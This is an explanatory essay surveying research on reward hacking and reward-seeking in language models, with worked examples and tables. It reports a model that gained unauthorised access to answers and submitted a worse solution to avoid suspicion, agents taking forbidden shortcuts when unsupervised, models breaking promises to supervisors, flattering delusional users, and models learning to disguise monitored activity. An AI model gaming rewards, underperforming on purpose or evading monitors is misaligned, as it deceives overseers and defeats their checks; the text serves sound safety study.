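A hidden test can be more decisive than a judge. MONA's coding experiment relied on tests the model hadn't written. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used coding tasks with deliberately garbled tests that no honest program could pass, so a pass proves that the model cheated. Of the 103 recorded runs they studied, 42 ended in a successful hack. They still needed an AI judge to find the sentences where the hacking happened. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.784 out of 1.

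Hidden tests only work if the model can't access them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented with its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

People's later outcomes are the closest measure of the intended objective, and in the hindsight user study they distinguished two assistants that immediate ratings did not. But they are slow to collect, and by then the model may have changed what people want. For a narrow fault, a simpler check may be better. For example, a program that compares the shopping assistant's claims with the product table ignores tone, so a charming tone can't raise the assistant's score. Combining measures is most useful when their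 errors have different causes.

### Final and best checkpoints

Two sound measurements of the same runs can still give opposite verdicts. Take two made-up training methods and their true win rates as training goes on:

| Method | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 58% | 66% | 65% |

Which of two methods looks better can depend on whether they are compared at their best checkpoints or their last. Much of PAR's apparent advantage came from comparing final checkpoints, which matter most to a team that can't measure quality often enough to find the best one.

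Picking the checkpoint with the best score also inflates the reported result. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 60%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest measured score will then average about 63%. This inflation is larger for methods whose scores vary more between checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this error.

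The result can also depend on luck and on the length of the training run. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for models that answer questions using a search tool: credit for exact answers only, partial credit for overlapping words (F1), and partial credit plus a reward for correct formatting. It measures the share of held-out questions answered exactly, which was 0.092 before training.

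The researchers repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events. Partial credit plus formatting led in the 180-step and 230-step comparisons. In the 230-step comparison, partial credit alone collapsed between steps 130 and 190, so stopping there would have made it look like a failure. But in the longest comparison, partial credit alone reached the top score of 0.352 at step 310, and the exact-answer reward also improved late. With three seeds and three stopping points, it isn't clear which reward is best.

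### Observed and hidden reward in small games

In an artificial world, researchers can write down the true goal and score it exactly. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, give the agent an observed reward and use a separate hidden reward to measure what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the games to text and gave them to four language models, with 100 episodes per game and at most 50 moves per episode.

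| Game | Model | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden area. The observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to take the long way round regardless. All the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

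In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model, went round the track.

The prompts gave the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but no goal or rules, partly so that models wouldn't recognise a famous test. Some of these failures may therefore be misunderstandings rather than deliberate rule-breaking. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version without extended reasoning, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem, because the reasoning model scored 48.42 without being told the goal. But stating the goal closed just over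 half the gap between the two models.

A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In Safe Interruptibility, the designers don't want the agent to avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 because it wrongly treated the tile as something to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom in every game tested. In Absent Supervisor, the two smallest learned to earn observed reward while their hidden score stayed near zero. Two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion model, whose training stopped early to save money, reached about 40 and 25. In Boat Race, the two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22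 and a hidden score of almost zero by going back and forth over one arrow.

These numbers are a little less bleak than the study's conclusion that training fails to correct the problem. The larger models in Absent Supervisor got much better by the designers' measure, though not by as much as the observed reward indicated.

Several fixes failed:

- Giving credit for individual moves instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour.
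- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for more random wording changed almost nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore. In their account, the models are good enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they never try the safe route and GRPO cannot reinforce it. But their results suggest that the reward matters at least as much. In Boat Race, the reasoning model earned 24.07 observed points by completing laps, and the trained models earned about 22 by cheating, so the observed reward barely differs between the two strategies. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more whenever the supervisor is away, so even an agent that explored perfectly would learn to take it then.

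A third game, Island Navigation, shows a pure exploration failure. Reaching the goal earns about 45 points, and the observed reward matches what the designers want. Most of the trained models still walked into the water, because drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering. Potential-based shaping is a natural remedy there, since the reward is correct and the only problem is finding it. It wouldn't help in Absent Supervisor, where it would preserve the shortcut as the best policy.

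### Good behaviour and the motive behind it

Even a perfect hidden score measures behaviour only in the situations tested. A well-known game agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Meek and colleagues distinguish this fault, goal misgeneralisation, from reward hacking, which is visible during training to anyone who looks closely enough. Goal misgeneralisation appears only when conditions change.

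A language model could learn to do whatever earns a high score from its grader, the person or system that scores its output. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, this model acts identically to one that learned the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader change what it does.

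They measure this by changing the beliefs. One copy of a model trains on invented articles and textbook pages in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Then

grader gap = (share of comprehensions from the first copy) − (share from the second).

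If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference would have a negative gap. Comparing the two shares is necessary because documents about comprehensions might make any model write more of them, regardless of who likes them.

The team applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while preferences between other authorities changed little. The clearest result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the task required it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

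| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% looks like excellent behaviour only if the 87% is ignored. The late checkpoint also broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before reading any documents.

Two checks support the method. On short Python tasks, models trained to please one particular authority showed the largest gap for that authority. When Redwood Research, another safety group, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, the grader gap rose from 33 points to 86. But the trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and a model that recognises the test can fake its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 followed the users' preference because it treated the contrast between user and grader as a test.

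The effect also didn't appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on a second model family, Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The Olmo result doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't necessarily make a model reward-seeking.

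If a reward-seeking policy and an honest one would write the same answers throughout training, they earn the same rewards, bonuses and costs and are the same KL distance from the reference model, so no shaping or constraint term built from those quantities can favour the honest one. For example, a constraint on false claims might hold whenever the shopping assistant expected someone to compare its answers with the product table, but fail in a shop where it expected no check. The value of the multiplier would not show this risk in advance.

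A policy that pursues the intended goal and one that seeks reward behave differently in training only where the reward and the goal conflict, and there the reward-seeker gets more reward. A shaping term or constraint that removes such a conflict therefore helps somewhat, even though it doesn't detect motives, because training would have favoured the reward-seeker there.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

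Training on more kinds of task is a common remedy for narrow tricks, but it may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, according to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*. In the toy model behind that hypothesis, the rarer the tendency towards reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be before it takes over. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help to test the hypothesis.

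In a made-up example, each kind of task has a trick that works only on that kind, while the general strategy of working out what the grader wants succeeds on all of them. The model starts out 1,000 times more likely to use the trick than the general strategy. Training has 100 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task, and each success multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1. Each trick gains weight only in the rounds for its own kind of task, while the general strategy gains weight in all 100.

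| Kinds of task | Final weight of the general strategy, relative to a trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 |

Honest helpfulness, or doing what the user wants, is also a general strategy. If the reward always matched the user's wishes, honest helpfulness would gain weight in every round and reward-seeking would have no advantage over it. Suppose the reward is wrong in 10 of the 100 rounds. Reward-seeking gains on honest helpfulness by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Stopping after 50 rounds cuts that to about 1.6. In this example, limits on training slow the drift towards reward-seeking, but only a better reward removes its cause. If the hypothesis is right, errors in the reward do more harm as training becomes more varied.

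Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that these motives already look less hypothetical, because current models hardcode test cases, train on test sets and play down problems to score well. Separate bad habits could also produce this behaviour, and the essay acknowledges that the misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent.

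### When hacking spreads

Learning to hack can also change a model's behaviour on tasks that offer no opportunity for hacking. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and others in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. The suggested reason is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. The jump in gpt-oss-120b's grader gap fits this account, since the coding styles in that test were unrelated to the hacks it had learned.

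If so, a developer can't treat a hack as a local fault that only lowers the score on one benchmark by a few points. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that penalising the hack afterwards may only teach the model what graders reward in that setting. They also cite Schoen and others (2025), who found that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

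MacDiarmid's team and several others tested inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training instead of the reward. If the prompt says that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, a model that rewrites the tests is following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to ignore what people want. Developers leave this permission out when they release the model. Højmark and colleagues say inoculation prompting helps only partly, citing a 2026 follow-up by Dubiński and others in which it still led to undesirable generalisation. The model has also practised rewriting tests, which may matter if someone later gives it a loosely worded instruction.

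Meek and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity that separates reasoning that commits to a hack from reasoning that declines one. They then capped activity along that direction in the already trained model. With a cap of 5, a reading of 8 becomes 5 and a reading of 4 doesn't change, so most of the model's reasoning is unaffected. This substantially reduced hacking with little loss of ability, and capping along directions found in coding tasks also reduced hacks in ordinary language.

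Using that internal reading as a constraint during training could make it less reliable. Meek and colleagues advise against exposing such monitors to optimisation, because capable models can learn to disguise the activity being monitored. The reading is useful partly because the model has not yet been trained to evade it.

### Making the hack readable

Reinforcement learning stores what it teaches in billions of parameters, where nobody can read it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, apply the same reward to a written prompt instead. Their tool, GEPA, works in a loop:

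1. A model attempts a batch of tasks using the current instructions.
2. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, and rewrites the instructions.
3. If the new instructions earn more reward on the same batch, GEPA tests them on other tasks and adds them to its pool of candidates.

They tried this on three flawed rewards. The first rewarded a model for choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever a hint pointed to it. The second rewarded agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed trust in AI. In the third, a model built chains of words and had to criticise its own answer, and an AI judge gave it higher marks if the criticism didn't mention the flaws.

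Optimised instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain language. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. They rarely explained why they corrected some of the delusional users and agreed with others.

People who can read a hack in the prompt can also delete it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the hacking instructions and keep the rest. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. They had told the editing model which hack to look for, which a developer could also do after reading the prompt.

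GEPA may be most useful to designers of shaped rewards before training. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts as GEPA to finish, so a developer could run GEPA first and read its instructions to see what the reward encourages. Using the shopping assistant's ratings, GEPA might produce an instruction to promise whatever feature the customer asks for. The developer could then add a penalty or a constraint before training changed any parameters.

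A clean prompt doesn't prove that the reward is safe, though. In two of the three settings, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, so training may find hacks that GEPA misses. The stronger model seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, so in most of the experiments it was explicitly asked to look for them. All the hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning. A few prompts encouraged hacking indirectly, without describing it.

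The method can also miss a fault that the original model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model hardly ever criticised itself, whatever its instructions, so the optimised prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. Similarly, if the original shopping assistant already exaggerated in most chats, the best prompt might not mention exaggeration.
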